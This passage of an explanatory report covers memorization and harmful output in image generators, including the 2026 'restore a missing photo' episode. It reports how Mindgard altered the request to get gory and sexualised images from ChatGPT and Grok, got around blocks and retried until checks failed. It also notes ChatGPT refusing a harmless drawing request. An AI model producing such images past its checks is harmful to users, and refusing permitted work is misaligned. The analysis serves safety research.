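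They then trained 16 small models without captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and generated about 65,000 pictures from each model. Simple pixel distance couldn't reliably identify copies because it also matched different pictures of blue sky. They therefore counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to other similar training images. They found copies of 1,280 different training images.

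Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, ran the test closest to normal use, with 100,000 prompts from real users. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose makers had removed many duplicates from its training data.

| Model | Prompts | Pictures generated | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 models | None | about 1.05 million | 1,280 different training images |
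| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the most duplicated images | 175 million | 109 different training images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of random training images | 9,000 | about 170 outputs with copied parts |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Real users' prompts | 100,000 | about 1,200 likely copies, including some false matches |

The last two rows use a much looser definition of a copy than the first two, so the table can't show that ordinary prompts lead to more copying than captions of duplicated images do. None of the four experiments gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt.

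Nasr and colleagues also extracted 23 images from Google's Imagen using the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated images, and concluded that Imagen memorizes at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion. That comparison is doubtful, because the captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images should yield more copies per caption than the 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. If more than 23 of Stable Diffusion's 109 copies came from its top 1,000, Stable Diffusion would have the higher rate. Their test on unusual images is more convincing. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

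### Why copies usually need a specific caption

Duplicate training images explain only part of the copying. In the 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images in a subset of LAION. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied from some of these groups, but only when the captions within the group were also similar.

They then trained copies of Stable Diffusion further on small image sets, changing only the captions. Copying was lowest when every image had the same uninformative caption, higher when each had a unique but random caption, and highest when each had its own description. Repeating an image with the same caption increased copying, but when the researchers spread the repeats over 20 different descriptions, copying fell even as the number of repeats increased. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from the model's memory.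 An empty prompt provides even less information for identifying an image than the uninformative caption in this experiment.

A caption of this kind works through the bracket in the guidance rule, which is the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the size of this difference for 500 prompts known to produce memorized images and 2,000 other prompts. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise still influences the layout, and different prompts with the same noise often lead to similar compositions. With a memorized prompt, the difference is unusually large and every starting point leads to the same picture. Measured at the first step of generating a single picture, the size of the difference identified 76% of memorized prompts with a false-alarm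 rate of 1%. With four pictures and ten steps, it identified 98%.

Of the 2,000 other prompts, 500 were random strings. A false-alarm rate of 1% allows at most 20 errors among the 2,000, so at least 480 of the random strings had brackets below the threshold. Random strings clearly don't act like memorized captions. The method can't detect copying from an empty prompt, however, because the bracket is then zero whatever the picture shows.

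Kim and colleagues explain why the bracketed term is large. If the model has learned an image-caption pair well enough, its first estimate with that caption is already close to the training image, while its estimate without the caption is close to the average of all images. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two estimates, which pushes the picture strongly toward the memorized image. Their proof assumes ideal estimates, but its conclusion fits what Wen and colleagues measured.

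A rough calculation shows how much a caption matters. Nasr and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images. If an empty prompt produced images in proportion to their frequency, an image that occurs 100 times in that set would appear once in 1.6 million attempts. With its own caption, an image flagged in their experiment appeared at least ten times in 500, which is about 32,000 times as often. With an empty prompt, the model may favour some duplicated images more than their frequency suggests, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

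An empty prompt is more likely to produce a picture typical of the training data, which depends on how the developer selected that data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion finished training on images that a program called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor had rated as attractive. Taylor and colleagues found that 25 web domains, mostly shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts, supplied about 36% of the images in the largest collection chosen this way. In art collections, the predictor favoured realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. We therefore expect an empty prompt to produce product shots, stock photographs and scenery.

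The predictor doesn't work as a safety filter, though. It gave nude paintings a median score of 5.45, and the minimum score for inclusion in the subset used to train Stable Diffusion was 5.

### When diffusion models begin to memorize

The lack of a caption can't be the whole reason that an empty prompt rarely reproduces training images, because small models trained without captions do copy theirs. The size of the training set matters too. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models without captions on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey portraits and generated 10,000 pictures at various points in training. They counted a picture as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

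The models began to produce good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training images after roughly 300 steps for each image in the set, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops training after the pictures become good but before copying begins gets almost no copies. With fewer than about 330 images, copying begins before the pictures are good, which fits the earlier model that mostly copied its 300 portraits.

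Bonnaire and colleagues show that a larger training set delays memorization even when every training step uses the whole set, so the delay is not only due to the model seeing each image less often. They suggest that networks first learn the broad patterns shared by many images, and learn the fine detail that separates individual images much later. Wider networks learned both sooner.

At the same ratio, a model trained on 160 million images would start memorizing at 48 billion steps, far beyond any practical training run. That extrapolation goes well past anything the experiments tested, and Stable Diffusion did memorize some images, probably because its training data contained duplicates and captions, which these experiments left out. When a caption fits only one picture, the model is in effect learning from a training set of one. An empty caption covers the whole training set, so memorization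 should begin much later for it.

Later work shows that image generators can reproduce some memorized images without a caption. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, with no prompt. Over thousands of cycles, the picture often settled on one scene and stayed there. Many of these scenes were memorized training images, such as stock photographs, brand watermarks and furnished rooms that online shops use to display different wall prints. Other researchers had already traced two of the rooms to duplicated images in LAION's data.

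The rooms stayed the same while the pictures on their walls kept changing. These images resemble the partial copies that Webster (2023) calls template verbatims in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. Webster also found such copies in newer systems whose makers had removed duplicates. So an empty prompt can in principle produce a memorized image. Sharma and Martiniani say that ordinary sampling rarely does, because each picture starts from fresh noise and goes through the process only once. They describe only commercial, harmless examples and don't give a rate for ordinary empty prompts.

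### Random characters in three products

In September 2026, the blogger Constantin Gonzalez described in *When AI Refuses to Dream* feeding random numbers and strings to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Stable Diffusion's images contained no text and had no visible connection to the input. They included a container ship, a group of workers in hard hats and a golden robotic bee in a snowy forest.

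The other two products treated the input as meaningful. Gemini turned a nine-digit number into a brass house number on a weathered door, and it reproduced a long identification code perfectly as embroidery on a hoodie. In another series, seven nine-digit numbers all appeared on old metal objects such as plates and keys. Strings of 256 characters tended to appear on glowing computer screens, although one produced a mountain lake with no text. OpenAI's model drew a diagram explaining the parts of an identification code.

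Gonzalez also asked Gemini to take inspiration from a number. Gemini returned no picture and replied that the number was a computer timestamp for a day in July 1999. This is good evidence that a language model processes the prompt, because a plain diffusion model can't answer in words.

Gonzalez's test is informal and doesn't measure harm. It shows nine pictures from Stable Diffusion, all harmless, which is far too few to draw conclusions about rare outputs. Each random string presumably came with new random noise, so we can't tell whether the string influenced the picture. Running several strings with the same noise, and one string with several noise samples, would separate the effect of the string from that of the noise.

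### How a language model changes a meaningless prompt

An image product can use a language model to read the user's prompt, infer what the user probably wants and write a description, which the image model receives as its caption. Developers can also rewrite prompts this way for safety, and *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) studies this use. Google and OpenAI don't publish how their image products work, so it isn't known whether they use a separate rewriting step or a single model that handles both language and images.

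If there is a separate step, the probability of a picture is a sum over the descriptions that the language model might write:

P(picture | prompt) = Σ P(description | prompt) × P(picture | description)

When a user enters a meaningless prompt, the image model instead receives a description written by a language model, something like "a brass plate on an old wooden door". The bracket in the guidance rule is then no longer zero, and guidance pushes the picture toward a description the user didn't write. This would explain why Gemini's pictures were so alike. If the language model nearly always associates a short number with a metal plate, nearly all the pictures will show metal plates, however varied the image model's own distribution may be.

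Having a language model rewrite the prompt could make harmful pictures rarer or more common. Post-training makes a language model unlikely to describe something violent or sexual for no reason, so rewriting should filter out much of what an unguided image model might produce. But if the language model does choose a frightening subject, guidance makes the picture more frightening than a weakly steered one would be. An invented description could also happen to match a memorized caption. For products that rewrite prompts, the language model's training data therefore matters as well as the images, which is relevant to the disturbing results some users get when they ask to restore a missing photo.

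### Sexual and violent output without a request

Most published tests for harmful images use prompts that already point toward harm. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned news captions into unsafe prompts for five open models. Prompts for hate speech led to unsafe pictures in 46.0% of cases, and prompts about self-harm in 34.5%. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used risky prompts about violence with two fast open models, and a classifier flagged 56% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 60% of those from FLUX Schnell. These figures show that the models can produce harmful images, but not how often they would do so from an empty prompt.

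The most widely used test set is I2P, from *Safe Latent Diffusion* by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022). It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote, covering subjects such as nudity and violence, though some don't mention anything inappropriate. Later work mostly uses I2P to compare defences. For prompts tagged as sexual, *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 24.74% to 10.26%. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found across the set from 646 to 15.

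Schramowski and colleagues also tested much less specific prompts. They combined the names of 50 nationalities with one ambiguous but non-sexual word and generated 100 pictures for each. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. Among the 100 training images closest to each phrase, the average was 22%, and for Japan it was 90%. The data and the outputs both show a strong association between Japan and nudity, and it's hard to think of a source other than the training images. But the researchers chose the word to expose this kind of bias, and it makes nudity far more likely than an empty prompt would.

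*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) has the largest sample of mostly neutral prompts. Stöckl gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns and generated ten pictures for each. The model's built-in safety filter blocked 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. That is below the 3% of LAION-5B that LAION's detector flagged, but the two detectors aren't comparable. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked harmless pictures of a computer clock, missed some sexual ones and, according to earlier research, ignored violence altogether. A few of the nouns were also vulgar.

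Stöckl's average of 1.76% would not be the rate for an empty prompt, even if the filter were perfect. The average weights every noun equally, so a rare tool counts as much as a dress, while an empty prompt gives more weight to whatever was common in the training data. Stöckl's images were also generated from definitions with guidance set to 7.5, whereas an empty prompt provides no guidance.

*Fake it till you make it* (2022) used Stable Diffusion with the safety filter off to generate pictures of 100 ordinary categories of animals and objects. Prompts for two categories, both items of clothing, produced some nudity. For one of them, the name alone was enough, and adding its dictionary definition made the problem worse. The paper does not report how often this happened.

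None of these three studies used an empty prompt or measured violence under neutral prompts, and all of them tested versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. They show that an early Stable Diffusion model sometimes produced nudity that nobody had asked for, but they can't support an estimate for violent or frightening pictures, or for any current product.

Open models can generate large samples of pictures on modest hardware. Stöckl needed about six seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, so 10,000 pictures from an empty prompt would take less than 17 hours. Checking them would take more effort. If one picture in 1,000 were violent, and a detector caught all of those but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, people would have to look at every flagged picture even though about ten of every 11 would be harmless.

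## The 2026 images produced from requests to restore a missing photo

In spring 2026, users found that ChatGPT and Gemini would sometimes "restore" a photo nobody had given them, and that many of the pictures were disturbing. Researchers at a security firm then altered the request and got pictures of injured, bound and dead people. The researchers blame violent images in the training data. The news reports are consistent with that explanation, but the wording of the request probably mattered at least as much.

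### From comic drawings to crime scenes

The first examples were harmless. *Gemini’s Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given* (Ludditus, 2026), from the start of May, describes asking Gemini to redraw a picture of a cat and a mouse without attaching one. Gemini drew a scared calico cat and a tiny mouse. Dozens of Reddit users had posted similar results, some from requests to redraw a missing picture as badly as possible. ChatGPT also produced images when no picture was attached.

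The request to restore a missing photo appeared on X that month, and Android Authority credits the discovery to an X user, Kris Kashtanova. Imperatrice (2026), in *Ne demandez pas à ChatGPT ou Gemini de restaurer une image vide*, notes that OpenAI had released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April, and that users liked its looser rules. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) describes the pictures people shared as often grotesque and surreal.

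In June the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had slightly altered the viral request and obtained gory and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT. The request didn't specify what the pictures should show. BBC journalists viewed several of them. One showed a man with a severe head injury, another a dead young woman covered in blood, and a third a frightened young woman tied up in a bare room. The people in the pictures were AI-generated adults.

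Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard said further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures.

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok produced nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. When Axios tried the request, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed and shared a video of the request working. SpaceXAI didn't comment.

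Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) describes a new image engine that OpenAI released in September, so the June pictures came from the previous one.

### Why the assistants drew anything

In Android Authority's own tests, ChatGPT and Gemini invented pictures under opposite conditions. When the writer sent ChatGPT the viral request with no attachment, it replied that there was no image, even after the writer insisted there was one. It invented pictures only when the writer uploaded a blank white image. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but invented pictures when there was no attachment. Most of these were odd but fairly harmless. The writer thought the third bordered on illegal, and the site didn't publish it.

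This difference suggests gaps in how each product handles its inputs. A blank file passes a simple check for an attachment, and it could be a completely faded photo, so almost any picture would count as a restoration. This can happen even if neither product was trained on unusually violent images.

The wording also pushed the assistants to produce something. TechNews reports that the viral request discouraged them from asking questions or requesting another upload, and Android Authority suspects that this, combined with the instruction to create an image, caused the problem. An assistant normally answers an uninformative message with a question, so ruling out questions removes its usual response. But this pressure isn't necessary, since Gemini also drew a picture in response to Ludditus's request about the cat and the mouse, which didn't discourage questions.

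Research on text answers helps explain where an invented picture comes from. Asadi and colleagues asked models questions about images but removed the images. They describe the images the models invented as a projection of the models' biases and their knowledge of the context. Naming the test a question came from made the answers significantly more accurate. The models evidently used small clues to infer what the missing image was likely to show.

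One of Ludditus's examples suggests that the same thing happens when an assistant can draw. In that conversation, ChatGPT described a grey tabby cat on a purple blanket with stars, although the user had attached nothing. If a language model passes a description like this to an image model, the image model will draw the cat.

None of this explains why the images are violent. The photos people want to restore are presumably mostly family portraits and similar pictures, so an assistant that fills the gap with the most likely photo should produce one of those.

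### How a hint changes the likely picture

According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), the altered request implied that the original picture was extremely graphic. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that the instruction looked perfectly innocent and stressed that it didn't name a subject. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a request can make a violent picture much more likely without naming a subject.

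A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 0.5% of the photos people want to restore are violent. Suppose also that people hint at something graphic in half of the requests about violent photos, but in only 0.5% of the requests about other photos. Among the requests with such a hint, the share of violent photos is then

(0.005 × 0.5) ÷ (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.005) ≈ 0.33

The hint raises the probability from one in 200 to one in three, although the photos and the model are unchanged. A request like this is close to degenerate with respect to the people, place and period in the picture, but not its mood.

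A model has to understand a hint to follow it, and newer image generators are better at this. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with five open models that combine language understanding and image generation. They switched off all external safety checks, gave each model 1,184 prompts chosen to produce unsafe pictures, and generated ten pictures per prompt. On one set of long, descriptive prompts, a classifier flagged 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 61% of those from Janus Pro, the worst of the combined models.

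Much of the gap seems to come from Stable Diffusion's failure to interpret the prompts. For 50 prompts with complicated wording, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled or only displayed text. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the share was still 75.5%. Janus Pro produced no garbled pictures in either case. The results can't be applied directly to the missing photos, because many of the prompts were explicit and ChatGPT wasn't among the models tested. But they show that a generator can produce more unsafe pictures because it interprets language better, even if its training images are no worse.

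The best evidence that the hint mattered is that the tone of the pictures changed with the tone of the request. Comic requests led to cartoons. The viral request implied that something about the photo was unusual, and it mostly led to strange pictures. The altered version implied something graphic, and it led to gore. However, this isn't a controlled comparison, because different people ran these requests on different products, and people tend to post their most striking results. Gemini's unpublished third picture also doesn't fit the pattern very well, since the viral request alone produced it.

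### What the training images contributed

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks the pictures show what is in the training data. Malwarebytes quotes him as saying that the dead woman isn't real but "is based on someone", or is a compilation of images of murdered women. Such a compilation would be what we have called recombination.

The model was almost certainly trained on images of real or simulated wounds, because it couldn't otherwise draw convincing ones. Those images could have been film stills, news photographs, medical images or pictures of stage make-up. OpenAI says that it detects and removes CSAM and other material that sexually exploits children from its training data. That commitment doesn't cover violence against adults, and outsiders can't check what the training images contain because OpenAI doesn't disclose them.

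Even if the hint triggered the violent images, the training data still matters. In the example above, suppose the developer had removed nine-tenths of the violent photos and the model had learned the new proportion. The same hint would then produce a violent picture about 5% of the time instead of 33%. Nightingale's explanation is therefore compatible with the one based on the hint, and the question is how much the training data and the hint each contributed.

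Axios found Grok's pictures more stylised and ChatGPT's more realistic, and Garraghan suggested that the two models had trained on different material. That may be right, but companies can also shape a model's style in post-training, and a language model that rewrites the request may specify an illustration in one product and a photograph in the other. The blood and nudity that appeared in both sets of pictures are more informative than the difference in style. We would expect this overlap if the request set the theme and each model supplied its own style, but also if both companies had trained on similar parts of the web, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

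The influence of the data is easier to detect in details that the request left open. Leng and colleagues gave their five combined models ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender, and they report the gender of the people in the pictures for four of the models. About 80% of the people in Bagel's pictures were women, compared with only 18% in Janus Pro's. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the models, though not necessarily from their training images alone. In two of the three ChatGPT pictures described above, the victim is a young woman. Three pictures that journalists chose to describe aren't good evidence that the model had learned a skew, but the same pattern across hundreds of pictures from a request that didn't mention women would be.

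### Why none of the pictures counts as a copy

The news reports don't identify a real photograph that matches any of these pictures. Without one, nobody can show that a picture is an exact or near copy, however realistic it looks.

The pictures vary, which is mild evidence against copying, because a prompt that triggers a memorized image in Stable Diffusion keeps producing the same picture. This evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, because a language model may write a new description for each attempt, and each description could in principle trigger a different memorized photo.

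ChatGPT can reproduce some pictures very closely. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) had ChatGPT-5 draw film posters from memory and checked each drawing against a list of the poster's details. The drawings failed only about 6% of the checks and never contained an invented object. But the researchers knew which poster each drawing should match, and famous posters appear all over the web. A crime scene photograph is likely to be much rarer, so the model is less likely to have memorized it.

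The same experiment is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's account of its own pictures. ChatGPT-5's written descriptions of the posters failed 45% of the checks, mostly because they included made-up details. Ludditus got a reply from Gemini that it had worked from a "predicted context", and Android Authority got one from ChatGPT that its picture was a hallucinated scene. Both replies are plausible, but they are generated text, not a record of what happened inside the product.

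### How the pictures got past the checks

OpenAI's rules exclude extreme gore except in contexts such as science, history, news and art. Malwarebytes reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, classifiers screen the text of a request and a second model reviews the picture before the user sees it. If both checks were running, they both failed, which explains how the user came to see the picture. It doesn't explain why the generator made the picture, since a perfect check would only have hidden it.

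The failure is surprising because ChatGPT titled the picture of the dead woman "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the system had described the content correctly. The title would have given any check that read it good reason to block the picture, unless the check treated the request as one to restore a historical or news photograph, which the rules might allow.

In one of Ludditus's examples, ChatGPT instead refused a harmless request for a badly drawn picture because it might break the content rules. It then attributed the refusal to the insulting words the request used to describe the drawing. That explanation may be wrong, but a system that blocks a clumsy drawing and allows an image of a murder victim is probably giving too much weight to the wording of a request relative to the picture itself.

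The looser rules of April can't be the whole explanation, because Malwarebytes reports that in February Mindgard had already published a different way to get nude pictures out of ChatGPT. Grok's checks were weak even against more direct requests. In an earlier test by reporters, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts.

Chance may explain why Axios got refusals from Grok while Mindgard got pictures. Suppose that 5% of attempts get past the checks. Someone who tries ten times will then see only refusals about 60% of the time, while someone who tries 100 times will almost certainly get at least one picture. The reports don't give the number of attempts by either Axios or Mindgard, so we can't estimate how often an ordinary user would see such a picture.

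### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Because the explanations predict different results, a researcher could test them by sending the same restoration request with a dark hint, a neutral hint, a cheerful hint and no hint, and generating many pictures with each version. The product and its settings would have to stay the same, and the people rating the pictures shouldn't know which version produced them.

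| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Violent training images | Violent pictures are about equally common with every version |
| The hint | Violent pictures are common with the dark hint and rare with the others |
| Pressure to produce something | Every version leads to invented pictures, but fewer if the assistant is free to ask for the file |
| A failed check | No particular pattern in what the model draws, but many violent pictures reach the user |

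If violent pictures made up 5% of the results with one version and 1% with another, about 300 pictures from each would be enough to detect the difference roughly four times in five. Rarer outcomes would need larger samples.

The researcher would also have to count pictures before the output check removes any. Suppose 30% of the pictures made with the dark hint were violent and the check blocked nine in ten of those. Only about 4% of the pictures that reached the user would then be violent, which would hide most of the hint's effect. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI could count the blocked pictures. Outsiders could run the comparison on open models with the checks switched off, as Leng and colleagues did, but the results might not carry over to ChatGPT.

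The last step is to search the training images for copies of the violent pictures, and to run the same search on a similar collection that the model never trained on, as a control. Only the companies can do this for their own products. If they found no copies, Nightingale could still be right that the pictures partly derive from photographs of real victims, but no single photograph would be the source.

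## Filtering harmful material out before training

Developers can make harmful material less likely to resurface by removing it from a scraped dataset before training. But filters miss some harmful items and delete many harmless ones. A model trained on the remaining data may also still combine harmless parts into something harmful. Most experiments on filtering used prompts that invite harm, so they provide only indirect evidence about degenerate prompts.

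### What each check removes and misses

Fast checks usually come first, so that slower ones have fewer items to process. Checking addresses against a list of blocked sites is fast, but it misses everything on unlisted sites. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl that researchers use to compare filters. Many images from sexually explicit websites had passed both a classifier for adult content and an image-text similarity filter, although checking their addresses might have been enough to exclude them.

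Word-list filters select pages by their text. The original version of C4 left out every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. A rule like this makes the same mistakes as a keyword search in an audit, and a single listed word in harmless text is enough to remove the whole page.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a more lenient rule to find text about dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. In one version of the filter, a classifier then examined some of the rest. A harmful document that avoids the listed terms therefore never reaches the classifier.

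Hash matching finds only illegal files that are already known. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, ran more than six million CommonPool images through PhotoDNA and removed all 92 that matched. They think the matches were probably false because Google's Gemini, which also screened the images, hadn't flagged them. That is weak evidence, since Gemini is no substitute for a child-protection organisation. The match rate is more persuasive evidence, because it was about 15 per million images, while Amazon confirmed at most about two per million in its own data. Whether the matches were false hardly matters for filtering, since removing 92 harmless images from more than six million barely changes the dataset.

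Classifiers can catch new material, but they tend to miss items that are unlike their training examples or that score just below the threshold for deletion.

Image datasets usually also go through a CLIP similarity filter like LAION's, which doesn't measure harm. The standard filter for CommonPool keeps the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest scores, about 3.8 billion.

In filtering, people mainly label examples for the classifiers. For DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, OpenAI started with a few hundred examples of violent or sexual pictures and of harmless ones. People then labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, with the threshold set so low that most of them were harmless. This reduced false alarms but didn't show which harmful pictures the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful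 pictures they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones. The filter can still miss harmful pictures that resemble nothing in the labelled data.

### How much a good classifier leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has one billion items, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful items | Harmless items |
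|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 900,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Left | 100,000 | 989,010,000 |

About 11 of every 12 deleted items are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless item in 100, but harmless items far outnumber harmful ones. Reviewers could save the harmless items by checking everything the classifier flags, but at one second per item this would take a full-time worker about a year and a half. It also wouldn't catch the 100,000 harmful items that the classifier missed.

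If h is the harmful share before filtering, r the proportion of harmful items caught and f the proportion of harmless items wrongly flagged, the harmful share afterwards is

h(1 − r) ÷ [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

In the example, the harmful share of the data falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. If a model given an empty prompt produced harmful material at the same rate, the chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 would fall from about 63% to about 10%.

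A lower threshold removes more harmful items but also more harmless ones. If it raised the catch rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, only 10,000 harmful items would remain, but the developer would lose about 100 million harmless ones.

Two classifiers can help, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose both have the error rates in the table and make their mistakes independently. Deleting an item when either one flags it removes 99% of harmful items and about 2% of harmless ones. Deleting it only when both flag it keeps nearly all the harmless items but removes just 81% of the harmful ones. A word list followed by a classifier also deletes only the items that both flag. In practice, two classifiers tend to miss the same difficult items, so the gain from combining them is smaller than this calculation suggests.

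### Early filters for image generators

OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images didn't violate its content policy. OpenAI accepted this because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. To test the filters, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or violent pictures, the filtered copy generally produced less of that content, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI warns that a model trained without the filters might also return such pictures for harmless prompts, but reports no test of this.

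Later in 2022, Stability AI used LAION's detector to remove adult content from the training data for a new version of its generator, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Microsoft lists a threshold of 0.1 for one version of the model, far stricter than the 0.5 that LAION recommended. Fortune (2022) reports that this filtering made explicit images harder to produce, while other new restrictions, such as those on imitating particular artists, had a different cause.

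The filter also sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset, and users had trouble generating pictures of them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the company loosened the filter within weeks and trained the model further. Neither announcement gives a rate of explicit output, so readers can't determine from them how much protection the strict filter provided or how much was lost when the company loosened it.

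OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual and hateful images. Relaxing the broad filters provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, and it occasionally made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic in a park.

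OpenAI then tested the released version on harmless prompts chosen because they tended to cause this problem, and it produced suggestive or borderline pictures for 0.7% of them. These prompts are much closer to neutral than requests for explicit pictures. But the system card doesn't give the early version's rate, and the improvement came from changes to how the system generates and checks pictures, not just from the data filter.

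### Filtering toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the broadest early comparison for language models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections of data. In one set of experiments, they took a version of C4 without the word-list filter, scored its documents with the toxicity detector Perspective, and deleted those that scored above various thresholds.

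| Documents deleted | Data kept | Change in average question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Losing so much data may explain part of the drop in question answering, but probably not all of it, because performance rose by 1.7% when the researchers instead deleted the least toxic 8% of the data.

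Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data, whereas Gehman and colleagues classed only 2% to 4% of their web pages as toxic with the same tool and threshold. The two datasets came from different sources, and toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as others, which matters if the 24% is a share of text volume rather than of documents. Still, such a large gap suggests that a threshold means little unless the developer also describes how the scoring worked.

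Most developers also filter for quality, typically by keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia or published books. Quality filtering improved question answering but made toxic output more common. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on both quality and toxicity. They don't fully explain the increase, because deleting the highest-quality text also made the models more toxic.

Removing a whole source also had mixed effects. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with 22 sources, scored 45.4 on the researchers' measure of toxic output after non-toxic prompts. The score fell to 42.1 without the pages that Reddit users had linked to, and rose to 49.4 without Wikipedia. Wikipedia was only about 2% of the data, so removing it hardly changed the share of toxic text, and some of the rise may be chance.

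Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on non-toxic pages. Their result is more relevant to degenerate prompts, because the model's unprompted output became much less toxic. It could still produce toxic text when given a prompt, as we would expect if the extra training made it less likely to start a toxic document but still able to continue one.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to prevent a model from ever acquiring certain knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons and some without. To find these documents, they used a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, removing 8.4% of the main dataset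 and 9.4% of a smaller one used at the end of training. Even with a classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they weren't shown the answer options together, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Models protected only by post-training could withstand less than a tenth as much. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protections, but it didn't restore the knowledge the filter had removed.

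The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. This limitation hardly matters for degenerate prompts, because they supply no information.

These results are encouraging for memorized material. A leaked address or a particular abusive post is also precise information that appears in very few documents, so a filter that finds all of those documents should prevent the model from reproducing it. The experiments didn't test this directly, though, and the researchers could accept losing many harmless documents because they were targeting one narrow subject.

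It is difficult to know how closely commercial practice matches this. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but none had given precise details of what and how much they removed or how they evaluated the result.

### The case for keeping some toxic data

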